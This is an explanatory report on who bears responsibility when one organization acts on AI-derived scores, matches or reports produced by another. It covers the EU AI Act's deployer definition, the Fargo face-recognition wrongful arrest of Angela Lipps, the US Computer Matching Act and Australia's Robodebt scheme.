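# Second-Hand AI Outputs: Who Is Responsible When an Organization Acts on AI Conclusions Made Elsewhere

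## What second-hand AI outputs are, and whom AI rules usually bind

A second-hand AI output is a score, match, flag, summary or report that one organization makes with an AI system and another acts on. Credit scoring is a familiar example. A credit agency runs software that turns someone's payment history and income into an estimate of how likely they are to repay a loan. A bank buys it and refuses the person a mortgage because the estimate is low. Quite possibly, nobody at the bank knows how the software works.

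The credit agency in this example is the source organization, which runs the AI system and passes on its output. The bank is the recipient, which acts on the output without running the system. The mortgage applicant is the affected person, whom the recipient's decision concerns or harms. These roles depend on the transaction, so a bank that buys credit scores may be the source when it sends fraud alerts to other banks.

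This also happens outside finance. Police act on face matches from neighbouring forces, as they did in an investigation in Fargo, North Dakota, that led to the wrongful arrest of a woman at her home in Tennessee. Ministries pay for consultants' reports prepared with AI, and prosecutors read police narratives drafted by software. AI laws mostly impose duties on those who make or run a system, and these recipients do neither. The laws therefore tend not to cover the organization that made the decision, though it may still have substantial duties to the affected person under credit, data protection or negligence law.

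### Four kinds of output

The European Union's AI Act, whose definitions are reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" among the outputs of an AI system. That list groups outputs by what the system produces. But a recipient's more practical need is to tell whether an output is right, and for that purpose it helps to separate scores, matches or flags, written reports, and recommendations.

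A score is a prediction about a person, usually a number but sometimes a rank or a label such as "high risk". A single score is hard to call wrong. If an agency gives an applicant a 5% chance of default and the applicant defaults, the estimate may still have been sound, since about one in twenty such people should default. A recipient can check the input data for errors, such as a missed payment that never happened or a debt belonging to someone with the same name, or check the agency's record over thousands of people.

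A match is a factual claim. Face-search software compares the measurements of one face with those of many stored faces and returns the nearest, even if the right person is not in the database, unless the operator has set a minimum similarity and no face meets it. Flags also depend on a cut-off. A payment or tax return is flagged when it crosses a threshold that somebody has set, and the recipient usually learns that it crossed but not by how much. Ordinary evidence, such as a shift record showing that the matched person was at work in another town, can settle whether a match is correct. Checking a result against evidence that comes from neither the same system nor the same data is called independent verification.

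Written reports, including summaries, translations, police narratives and consultants' studies, contain many claims. Some may come from a model and others from the person who signed the report, and they look alike on the page. Checking such a report properly means going back to the underlying material, which takes time that the report was usually meant to save.

A recommendation proposes an action, such as interviewing five particular people or inspecting one house before another. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical hiring pipeline. Software extracts structured information from each CV, converts it to a numerical representation, scores its similarity to the job description and ranks the applicants. Human recruiters then decide from the shortlist. If a recruitment agency runs this pipeline and sends an employer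 only the top five names, the employer can't tell whether the best candidate was wrongly ranked sixth, however carefully it judges those five.

### Receiving a result without the tool

How much a recipient can do also depends on whether it knows it has an AI-derived input. An AI-derived input is any item in a decision file that an AI system wholly or partly produced, whether or not the file mentions the system. Some recipients know because the source told them. For example, a face-search match may arrive with the name of the system, or the contract for a credit score may describe the model.

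Other organizations are not told that AI was used but could find out by asking or by examining the file. This group should grow in the EU, because the AI Act's transparency duties began to apply in August 2026. They require providers of generative systems to put a machine-readable mark on the images, audio, video and text their systems produce. Systems authorised by law to detect or prosecute crime are exempt from this requirement, so a police narrative may well arrive unmarked.

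Some recipients cannot find out whether a conclusion came from AI. A detective may phone a colleague in the next county with a name that an AI system produced, and the colleague may file it as a tip. A supplier may refuse to describe its model because the model is a trade secret. Sometimes the source does not know either, because a subcontractor used a chatbot without saying so. Any rule that begins "whoever relies on an AI output must" is hard for these recipients to follow, because they have no way to know that it applies to them.

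Even a fully informed recipient is in a weaker position than an organization that bought the tool. The buyer could compare vendors and run trials before signing. If the tool is for face recognition, the buyer can also set the match threshold, repeat the search with a sharper photograph, and look at the second-ranked face as well as the first. Article 3 of the AI Act defines "instructions for use" as what the maker tells the buyer about a system's intended purpose and proper use, but it has no corresponding term for information that accompanies a single result.

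*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that runs from the developer of a model, through the firms that adapt it and the users who generate output from it, to recipients, who experience the AI's action "without having had any part in producing it". Unfortunately, the term "recipient" covers both the bank that buys a score and the applicant the bank turns down, even though the bank has power over the applicant but not the reverse.

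Reed and colleagues' account of why knowledge fails to move down the chain is more useful. Firms keep what they know about a system's weaknesses confidential, and some do not know that they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when one firm's component is combined with another's, so they stay hidden until someone uses the system. These points concern users, who at least operate the system. A recipient is one link further away and may have no contract with anyone but the source.

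### Provider, deployer or neither

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers and deployers. Under Article 3, a provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and then sells it, gives it away or puts it to use under its own name or brand. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The Act groups both with product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives as "operators". All six roles are defined by a connection to an AI system, so holding a system's output does not by itself put an organization in any of them.

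The bank in the mortgage example is clearly not a provider. Whether it is a deployer depends on the meaning of the phrase "under its authority". *Who is a deployer within the meaning of the European AI Regulation?*, a Swiss banking-law commentary from cdbf.ch, distinguishes using a system from the mere "enjoyment" of it and its results, and treats only those with some control over the system as deployers.

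The European Commission's later *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that authority means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how the organization uses it, "including its outputs". That phrase could cover the bank, which decides how to use the score. But the Commission joins the two conditions with "and", and the bank never decided to deploy the system.

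In the Commission's examples, a company that commissions an advertisement but has no say over whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. Neither is anyone who receives AI-generated content without authority over the system's use in generating it. The Commission "strongly" encourages such actors to preserve labels, and their obligations under other laws remain unchanged.

The guidelines behind this reading are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. They also concern Article 50, which covers chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition and published text. A credit score is hardly "content" in that sense, so applying the reading to scores requires an inference. The inference is modest, because Article 3 defines "deployer" once for the whole Act.

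The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, addresses scores more directly. High-risk systems are those that must meet the Act's heavier requirements. One of the draft's examples is a credit agency that deploys a scoring system and shares the scores with third parties, who use them to decide on loans, housing, healthcare or phone contracts. The Commission explains that the system counts as high-risk even when the deployer and the party using the score to make a decision are different organizations. The example therefore keeps the scoring system under regulation and treats the lender as someone other than the deployer.

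The applicant may lose the right to an explanation as a result. Deployers of high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. Punzi and colleagues note that the Act's right to a meaningful explanation is a right to an explanation from the deployer. That right, in Article 86, covers decisions that the deployer itself takes. If the agency is the deployer and the bank takes the decision, one can reasonably argue that the right never arises. No court has been able to settle this because the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the Act takes full effect in 2028.

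A recipient can become a deployer by taking control of how an AI system is used. If a bank hires a contractor to run a scoring system on its behalf and under its control, the Commission counts the bank as the deployer. A lender that buys a standard score remains a recipient. A lender is harder to classify if it tells a scoring agency which customers to model and which cut-off to apply, and gets back a yes or a no. Under the Commission's test, the answer would depend on whether the lender had in effect decided what the system would be used for and how.

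### How incident research assigns roles

Researchers who study AI failures have adopted the Act's two roles, so their work has the same gap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies had warned investors about the kind of harm that later occurred. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and kept the 1,901 involving a company that had filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the event. In half of these (950), no filing before or after the event named the type of risk.

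To decide which company is responsible for an incident, they identified its provider and its deployer under the definitions in Article 3. One language model coded the incidents from a written codebook, and a second re-coded a tenth of them as a check. The two models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.86 and 0.92 on the provider and between 0.66 and 0.84 on the deployer. The deployer range is the widest of any label they report and has the lowest minimum. It is evidently easier to tell from a news story who made a system than who was using it.

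The codebook has fields for the deployer, the provider, the upstream provider (the supplier of the component that failed) and the "AI subject" (the person, group, organization or other living entity harmed). It has no field for an organization that acts on someone else's output. The closest it comes to a rule on second-hand outputs is an instruction to treat whoever made an output, not a page or account that only publishes it, as the deployer.

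Suppose one police force runs a face search and sends the resulting name to a second force, which arrests the wrong man. Coders would record the first force as deployer, the software company as provider and the man as subject. The codebook dates the harm in a wrongful arrest after a false match from the arrest itself, yet the force that made the arrest fits none of the role fields. Two other fields might capture something about its part. Coders may add a second sector for a decision that someone made in reliance on an output, as when police act on a mistranslation, but here that would add nothing because the search already counts as law enforcement. Another field records whether a person approved the output before it took effect, but not whom that person worked for.

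Recipients can appear in the data as victims. Organizations can be AI subjects, so a ministry that pays for a consultant's report full of invented references could be one. A recipient that passes the harm on to someone else does not appear in the data.

The study was designed to compare incidents with the filings of companies that made or ran the systems, so its role fields can't show how many of the 9,001 incidents caused harm through a second organization. A listed bank that refused loans because of a faulty score it had bought would not count as implicated. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had warned of the relevant risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the system and in 24% where they only deployed it. Eight companies account for 87% of the disclosed incidents, so this difference may owe as much to those particular companies as to their roles, and it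 may not mean that recipients warn even less often.

### Who should answer

Some proposals for filling the gap would make the recipient check the output, because the recipient makes the decision and holds the rest of the file. Others would make the source answerable, because only the source can inspect the system. The EU's Court of Justice moved in that direction for credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment. Reed and colleagues argue for sharing responsibility along the supply chain according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, though the regulated user would still answer first.

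A different approach attaches the duties to the output, so that they still apply when it is passed on. The source would include a provenance record (which system made the output, when, from what inputs and with what human review) and send every recipient a correction if the output proved wrong. Some would go further and let recipients refuse AI outputs, as a prosecutor might refuse AI-drafted narratives. Two opposing views see little need for new rules. One holds that contracts are enough, because recipients can negotiate warranties, audit rights or a ban on undisclosed AI, although the affected person is not a party to those contracts. The other holds that ordinary liability law is enough, because whoever was careless pays for the loss, but this depends on the affected person discovering that an AI output was involved.

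## How errors survive and grow when an AI output changes hands

In 2025, a Fargo police investigation put Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Elizabethton, Tennessee, in jail for 163 days. Fargo police did not own face-search software and got her name from a neighbouring department that did. Journalists, lawyers and two police chiefs have since described the case in enough detail to trace how the search result led to her jailing and where someone could have stopped it.

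Parts of the story are still disputed. Lipps sued the city and one of its detectives for $10 million in September 2026. The city denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### From a fake ID to a jail cell

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake IDs, including a US Army card, to take tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Fargo police investigated, as did police in West Fargo, a separate city with a similar case. West Fargo police use Clearview AI, which compares a photograph with billions of others that the company has collected from the internet. Such searches can be cheap. For example, the department paid Clearview $1,000 in 2020, according to *West Fargo Police Department*,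 an entry in Atlas of Surveillance, a database of police technology.

West Fargo's intelligence unit searched for the face on the suspect's fake ID. Clearview returned a photo from Lipps's social media, and West Fargo sent the result to Fargo. WDAY News, a local broadcaster that obtained Fargo's file on the case, reported that a Fargo detective then looked at Lipps's social media accounts and driving-licence photo and wrote in the charging document that she appeared to be the suspect, based on her facial features, body type, and hairstyle and colour. WDAY also reported that nobody from the department contacted her.

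Coen (2026), in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, reproduces the police department's timeline, in which detectives sent the case to the county prosecutor on 2 June. Prosecutors charged Lipps with eight felonies, on 1 July according to police and on 30 June according to her. A judge signed a nationwide warrant on 1 July. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July, while she was looking after a neighbour's four young children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers flew her to North Dakota on 30 October. She appeared in court the next day and could not pay the $100,000 bond.

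Her court-appointed lawyer in Fargo, Jay Greenwood, asked for her bank records. As he explained in Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother*, the records showed that she was in and around Elizabethton at the time of the thefts, depositing Social Security cheques and buying cigarettes and gas. The prosecutor learned of this evidence on 12 December. The detective first interviewed Lipps on 19 December, and on 23 December the detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to drop the charges. The jail released her on Christmas Eve, by which time she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

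Reports of her time in custody range from five to six months. She was held for 163 days, from 14 July to 24 December, 108 of them in Tennessee and 55 in Fargo. The face match may not account for all of her time in Tennessee, because the authorities there also held her over alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. Greenwood says she also fought extradition, and Fargo police say they cannot tell whether the probation matter or the extradition fight caused the delay.

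The two sides disagree more sharply about when Fargo police knew that Lipps was in custody. The department says its detective learned this only on 5 December. Her lawyers told CNN they had seen a 14 July email notifying various North Dakota law enforcement staff of the arrest (Sottile, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*). Both accounts could be true if the email went to other agencies or nobody passed it on.

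Accounts also differ on which image police searched. Greenwood has said that police submitted poor stills from overhead security cameras. Fargo's police chief at the time said in March 2026 that West Fargo had searched the photo on the ID, and Lipps says the same in her complaint, so that version has better support.

### Two police chiefs' accounts

Fargo's explanation changed within a few days. In mid-March 2026 the police chief, Dave Zibolski, said in WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation* that face recognition had not been the only basis for the case. His department was then attributing the search to the North Dakota State and Local Intelligence Center, a state body that runs face searches for police forces. On 19 March he learned that the match had come from West Fargo. He says that neither he nor his senior staff had known that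 West Fargo had a face recognition system.

At a news conference on 24 March, Zibolski acknowledged that the detectives had "assumed, wrongly" that West Fargo had searched the surveillance photos along with the ID photo. WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* reports that the detectives also mistook the ID in West Fargo's case for the one the thief had used in Fargo on 9 May. They had not sent their own surveillance photos to the state centre. Zibolski said he would not have allowed a West Fargo result into the investigation if he had known about it, because "we don't know how it's run or how it's overseen."

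In KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*, West Fargo police chief Pete Nielsen said his department had used the software since 2020 and let only two trained officers operate it. He said the department treated the result as pointing to a possible suspect, and that once it sends such information to another agency, "it's their job" to examine it and decide about charges. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, West Fargo police said they had shared the result at Fargo's request and that their own detectives did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in the West Fargo case.

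These accounts are largely compatible. Two departments had the same search result, but the one that ran the search charged nobody, while the one that received the result sought a warrant. One pair of departments can't establish a rule, particularly as they were investigating different thefts and may have had different evidence. Still, this difference is what we would expect if a result looks firmer to people who did not see how it was produced.

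### Uncertainty drops out

A name is easier to pass on than the uncertainty about it. The officer who runs a face search sees the other candidates, but a colleague in another city may receive only one name and a picture. Clearview requires police to treat its matches as potential leads, but Lipps alleges that Fargo presented her match as a positive identification, according to Fox News' *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026).

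It is easy to slip from calling someone a potential suspect to saying the system identified them. At the news conference he had called to explain the errors, Zibolski said that West Fargo's system "made that identification of Ms. Lipps", then corrected himself: "It's not an identification, it's a potential suspect".

Passing on the similarity score along with the name would be of limited help. The score measures how alike two photographs are, not the probability that they show the same person or that this person robbed a bank. A detective who reads "97% similar" as "97% likely to be guilty" is worse off than one who has only the name. To estimate the chance that a match is right, the recipient would also need to know how often the system returns the wrong person for photographs of that quality and how likely the right person is to be in the database.

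### The recipient cannot see the inputs

West Fargo used Clearview to find faces like the one on the card, and the search may have done exactly that. But the photo on a fake ID need not show the person carrying it, as Zibolski pointed out in March, so even a perfect search could still have led to someone who had never been near the bank. Fargo's detectives wanted to identify the woman on the video, but the search had looked for matches to the photo on the card.

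To spot this, they needed to ask West Fargo which image it had searched, because the result is a name and a face whether the search used a surveillance still or an ID photo. Apparently nobody asked until more than nine months after the case went to prosecutors. When Fargo finally had the state centre search the surveillance photos in March 2026, the search returned other potential suspects.

The same problem affects outputs that don't involve faces. A ministry reading a consultant's summary doesn't see which documents the consultant left out. The AI system may have accurately summarized the wrong documents, in which case an audit of the system would find no error.

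### A lead hardens into a fact

In West Fargo, Lipps was a possible lead. The Fargo detective then wrote in the charging document that she appeared to be the suspect. The prosecutor charged her, a judge issued a warrant for her arrest, and the Tennessee jail booked her as a fugitive from justice. Her legal position worsened at every stage, but the only further evidence made public is the detective's comparison of photographs. Zibolski says his officers took additional steps that did not involve AI, but he declined to describe them while the investigation was open.

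Comparing photographs is a poor check on a face search. The software picks people because they resemble the picture, so anyone it picks wrongly will usually resemble the picture too. Nate Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, says in A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) that this resemblance "taints the rest of the investigation." One of Lipps's lawyers suggests that police should have shown witnesses her photo among those of several other people. That would have been better than nothing, but a witness could pick out a look-alike for the same reason the software did.

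The detective's comparison had some independent value because it included body type, which an ID photo does not show. But according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps says in her complaint that her build, facial features and tattoos differ from those of the woman on the video. Only another kind of evidence could have settled the matter. Her bank records did so within days of reaching the police, and Wessler says police also had the thief's fingerprints and DNA.

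The blame falls largely on ordinary bad police work. An officer who sought a warrant on an anonymous phone tip without checking where the person had been would have made the same mistake without AI. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told CNN that most mistakes with AI in policing also involve human error. The evidence is different, however, because a search of billions of photos tends to produce an innocent person who looks like the suspect. A malicious or mistaken tip usually names someone who looks nothing like the suspect, which an officer can see from a photo. Wessler also blames automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking.

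### Copies look like corroboration

Investigators rightly give more weight to a conclusion that two sources reach independently. If one source copied the other, that extra weight is unjustified, and it can be large.

Suppose a benefits agency screens 10,000 people for fraud, and 100 of them (1%) have committed it. Its system flags 90% of those 100 people and 5% of the other 9,900. That is 90 guilty people and 495 innocent ones, so 15.4% of the 585 people flagged have committed fraud. Someone who knows only that a person was flagged should think the person is probably innocent.

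Now a second agency copies the flag into its own records. All 585 people have both flags, and the probability that any one of them is a true case is still 15.4%. But a caseworker who sees both flags takes them for separate findings from two equally good systems. If they were, the second system would have flagged 81 of the 90 true cases (90%) and about 25 of the 495 innocent people (5%), and the probability that someone with both flags is a true case would be 76.6%.

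Each flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 18, which is 90% divided by 5%. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18 to 99 after one flag. If the caseworker counts the copy as new evidence, the odds reach 324 to 99, a probability of 76.6%. Counting the same flag a third time would raise the apparent probability to 98.3%, although nobody has learned anything since the first flag.

Systems can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. If the second agency runs its own software on the same faulty payroll data, it might catch 90% of the true cases but also repeat half of the first system's false alarms, because those came from the data. A second flag would then be only weak evidence that the first was correct.

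| Where the second flag comes from | True cases with both flags | Innocent people with both flags | Probability of a true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first flag | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| Another system that repeats half the false alarms | 81 | about 248 | 24.7% |
| A fully independent system | 81 | about 25 | 76.6% |

The Fargo case may resemble the middle row. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest* (Carmenaty, 2026) reports Lipps's allegation that the detective received results pointing to her from both the West Fargo analyst and the state intelligence centre. Zibolski has described only the West Fargo result and said that the state centre never got the surveillance photos. If there were two results, they may have come from the same ID photo, and Nielsen says that West Fargo's software is similar to the state's. Two such searches would tend to pick the same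 look-alike, and neither could establish whether the woman at the bank was the woman in the ID photo.

The caseworker can avoid this error by counting origins instead of messages. That is hard when the second agency forwards the flag under its own letterhead, perhaps reworded, without saying where it came from. A provenance record would show the caseworker that both flags came from the same run of the same system.

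### Nobody recalls the error

A source organization that discovers a mistake could send recipients a correction notice, but West Fargo had no obvious occasion to send one. It had described Lipps as a possible suspect, a caution that should have protected her. That description was still true after she turned out to be innocent, so West Fargo had nothing to retract.

Little of the information that could have exposed the error went back the other way either. Greenwood says that Lipps told the authorities from the start that she had never been to North Dakota. When the jail in Fargo books someone, its staff notify the State's Attorney's Office, not the police who investigated the case, so by the department's account its detective did not know for 144 days that anyone was in custody because of the match. Once the detective knew, it took 19 days to free her.

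Her release did not clear her name. The judge dismissed the charges "without prejudice", so prosecutors can bring them again, and Fargo police said in 2026 that they might. Her lawyer, Dane DeKrey, said in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) that he had asked for a specific admission that Lipps had no part in the fraud and had not received one. Zibolski's reason was that the fraud seemed to involve a large, organized group and police did not yet know who belonged to it. Bank records from Tennessee show that Lipps was not at the counter in Fargo. They do not rule out some other role, but nothing public connects her to the group except the match. An organization that withdraws an AI output only after proving it false may never withdraw it, because innocence is often impossible to prove.

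### Each party assumes that another has checked

Early on, Zibolski defended the case by saying that others had reviewed it. The State's Attorney had found probable cause and issued the charges, and a judge had reviewed them again before signing the warrant. Nielsen argued that checking the lead was Fargo's job. Clearview argued that its technology "generates leads, it does not make identifications". According to Zibolski, Fargo's detectives thought West Fargo had already run the search that mattered.

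Each of these positions is reasonable on its own. A judge deciding on a warrant is not supposed to reinvestigate the crime, and a small department that helps its neighbour can't supervise the neighbour's detectives. Things go wrong because everyone counts the other reviews as protection. The prosecutor and the judge worked from what the detective had sent them. If the detective did not know that West Fargo had searched only the ID photo, they could not have learned it from the file. The same would be true if, as Lipps alleges, the detective failed to disclose it. Like the copied flag, their approval therefore added authority to the match without adding evidence for it.

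Nielsen's division of labour is the more defensible of the two chiefs' positions, since Fargo made the decision and could have asked for Lipps's whereabouts. But that division works only if the recipient knows that the checking has been left to it. Fargo had no policy on face recognition at the time. Its new chief, Travis Stefonowicz, told Fox News this was because the department did not run face searches itself. It adopted a policy the day after the news conference. West Fargo already had rules that, according to Lipps's complaint, restricted the software to specially trained officers and prohibited arrests based solely on a match. Those rules applied to West Fargo's officers, but the decision to arrest was Fargo's.

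## The case for making the recipient check: data shared between public agencies

West Fargo's police chief defended his officers by saying that checking a face match was the receiving department's job. A good argument for applying his position generally is that whoever uses power over a person must have their own grounds for doing so. If a benefits office stops a payment, the claimant can ask why, and "another agency's computer flagged you" is a poor answer because it gives only someone else's conclusion.

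Courts enforced this principle long before AI. In *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland in England. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal. Parliament had given the decision to the housing minister, who could weigh the objection but had in effect let the agriculture minister decide.

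Only the recipient knows what it will do with an output, and so how sure it needs to be. If 15% of flagged people have committed fraud, a flag may justify a letter asking for payslips, but it does not justify stopping someone's rent money. The recipient can also usually contact the person, who may know at once what went wrong. And a duty to check before acting against someone applies even if the agency doesn't know an AI system was involved.

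### How the 1988 Act works

The United States has imposed such a duty on part of its government since 1988. By the 1970s, federal agencies were using computers to compare their files on individuals. In 1977, for example, the welfare department compared federal payrolls with welfare rolls to find government employees who were receiving improper payments. The Congressional Research Service report *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022) traces the 1988 law to concerns in Congress that nobody was supervising these matches properly and that people could lose benefits over inaccurate data with too little chance to object.

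The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 amended the Privacy Act of 1974, the main federal law on government files about individuals. It sets a procedure for matching records between a "source agency" that discloses them and a "recipient agency" that receives them. The 1988 act does not mention AI, and other laws must authorize the matching itself.

The two agencies must first make a written agreement that states the purpose and legal authority for the match, which records they will compare, how they will verify the results, and any assessments of the records' accuracy. They must send Congress a copy, and the agreement cannot take effect until 30 days later. Anyone may ask to see it. The agreement lasts at most 18 months, after which the agencies may renew it for up to a year if nothing about the match has changed.

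A Data Integrity Board has to approve the agreement. Every agency that takes part in matching must have such a board, made up of its own senior officials, including its inspector general (the internal watchdog) if it has one. The board reviews the agency's matches every year. Normally it cannot approve a match without an analysis showing that the match is likely to be cost-effective.

The central rule is that no agency may stop or reduce a person's benefits, issue a final denial, or take other adverse action because of a match until it has independently verified the information. Congress defined verification as investigating and confirming the specific facts on which the agency relies. If the match concerns money, those facts are the amount, whether the person actually had access to it, and when they had it. The agency must also send the person its findings, explain how to contest them, and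 wait for the response period the benefit program allows, or 30 days if the program has none.

A state unemployment office can check its claimants against the National Directory of New Hires, a federal list of people who have recently started jobs. Ortiz quotes an agreement in which the state accepts that an entry on the list is not conclusive evidence of where someone works. The office therefore uses a hit only to decide whom to investigate. It must then establish, perhaps by asking the employer, that the claimant took the job, what it paid and in which weeks. Next it writes to the claimant and waits for a reply, since she may say she never started. A House committee explained in 1990 that nobody should lose a benefit because their name came up as a "raw hit", and that there could be "no general presumption that information obtained from a computer is necessarily correct."

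The source agency helps enforce the rule. It must stop sending records if it has reason to believe the recipient is not verifying them, and it cannot renew an agreement until the recipient certifies that it has complied. Anyone harmed when a federal agency breaks the rule can sue that agency. The Social Security Administration (1997) instructed its front-line staff to verify matched data independently and to give people advance notice of any adverse action.

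Supervision has been weaker than the Act's text suggests. In 1990 Congress let the boards waive verification for information that covers only a person's identity and the benefits the source agency itself paid, provided there is a "high degree of confidence" that it is accurate. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, proposed guidance on the waiver in 1991 but never finalized it. OMB's regular reports to Congress on the Act effectively ceased after Congress cut reporting requirements in the 1990s. In 2014 Congress's auditors found that agencies interpreted the scope of the Act differently.

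### Sharing that the Act does not cover

The Act covers only computerized comparisons of records that are used to decide who qualifies for a federal benefit or to recover payments or debts under a benefit program, or that involve federal personnel or payroll records. It does not apply when an official compares two lists by hand.

Most police sharing falls outside it as well, because an arrest has nothing to do with eligibility for benefits. Congress also expressly excluded matches that a criminal law enforcement agency runs to gather evidence against a named person it is already investigating. Other exclusions cover tax administration, foreign counterintelligence, security clearances, and fraud matching by the federal health department and its inspector general. The exclusion for fraud matching is hard to defend, because a fraud flag is the sort of result that needs checking.

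According to Ortiz, the Act does not apply to matches that involve private companies and their data, so it does not require an agency that buys a commercial risk score to verify the score. It also does not cover local governments that share information without using federal records, as the police did in Fargo. It protects only US citizens and permanent residents.

AI also raises the question of whether a prediction is a comparison of records. Software that compares a claimant's tax record with her benefit record is plainly running a match, but software that uses one agency's files to score new claimants by their resemblance to past fraudsters may not be. Even if the Act did apply, an agency could not confirm a 30% risk of fraud the way it confirms a salary. It would have to look for the fraud. That seems right, because the agency then uses the score to choose whom to investigate and bases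 any action on what the investigation finds.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example of an agency that stopped making the check. The scheme used data matching and division, not AI.

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government compared the earnings that welfare recipients had declared with the tax office's records of their pay. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year, so the welfare department spread them evenly over 26 fortnights.

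Suppose a woman has no work for the first half of the year, claims benefits and correctly reports that she earned nothing. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Judged by that average, she earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, hid A$13,000 of income and has to repay benefits.

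Officials had previously treated such a discrepancy as a reason to investigate, and could get payslips from employers. Under Robodebt, the department asked recipients to explain the discrepancy, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the department used the average.

The government conceded in court in 2019 that it could not validly base a debt on averaging alone. In 2021, when approving a class-action settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

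Even if the tax office's figures had been accurate, the debts would still have been wrong, because the recipient averaged annual income to estimate fortnightly income. A duty on the source would have done little to prevent this. The American Act would have required the department to confirm the period in which each person had the income, which it failed to do. But a legal duty is not enough. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit Australian welfare law, and the scheme still went ahead. Published agreements and review boards at least make it harder to hide such a warning.

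### What European law asks of the sender

European law puts more of the work on the sender. Member states must write the EU's Law Enforcement Directive (2016) into national law for their police and prosecutors. Article 7 requires these authorities to keep data based on facts apart from data based on personal assessments, as far as possible. Before sending data, an authority must check their quality, as far as practicable. It must also include the information the recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete, reliable and current the data are. If the data turn out to have been incorrect, it must tell the recipient without delay.

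Under such a rule, a department in West Fargo's position would probably have had to tell Fargo which photograph it had searched. But the phrases "as far as possible" and "as far as practicable" leave a busy police force plenty of room to do less. An AI output also fits poorly into the first requirement's distinction between facts and personal assessments. A face match is not an established fact, and "personal assessment" suggests the opinion of a witness or an officer. Treating a match as an assessment would make sense, because the distinction is meant to stop the recipient from mistaking a judgment for an observation.

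The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most uses of personal data in the EU, including those of benefit agencies. Under Article 19, an organization that corrects or erases someone's data must tell every recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The person can ask who those recipients are. But the GDPR's definition of "recipient" leaves out public authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry under EU or national law, so an agency that obtained a wrong record while investigating someone might never be told of the error.

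Under a similar rule in the US Privacy Act, a federal agency must log most of its disclosures and tell those who received a record when it corrects the record or notes that the person disputes it. The duty to tell recipients about a correction applies only when the person requested it, so an agency that finds its own mistake does not have to tell anyone under this provision.

The Privacy Act also requires an agency to make reasonable efforts to ensure that a record is accurate before sending it to most outsiders, but not before sending it to another federal agency. The agency that makes a decision about someone must keep the records it uses accurate enough to be fair to that person. Congress thus put most of the burden of ensuring accuracy on the recipient in 1974, before it wrote the matching rules.

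The European duties would make a recipient's check easier and better informed, but they can't replace it, because a sender may not know what question the recipient will use the data to answer.

### US federal data sharing in 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025 the Trump administration has pushed federal agencies to pool their records. The largest dispute concerns SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a Homeland Security system that let government agencies check immigration status before granting benefits or licences. An executive order in March 2025 directed Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration to help states check the citizenship of their voters. By 22 May the two agencies had connected SAVE to Social Security records, added citizens born in the United States and allowed bulk searches. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *League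 of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that they had made these changes without publishing notice or giving the public an opportunity to comment.

The duty to verify appears to remain in law, since the court described the 1988 Act as current in June 2026. But it gives voters little protection, because registering to vote is not a federal benefit. The League of Women Voters (2026), one of the groups that sued, limited a computer-matching claim in its amended complaint to any use of the new SAVE to decide eligibility for federal benefits. When a state runs its voter roll through the system, any duty to verify must come from its agreement with Homeland Security or from election law.

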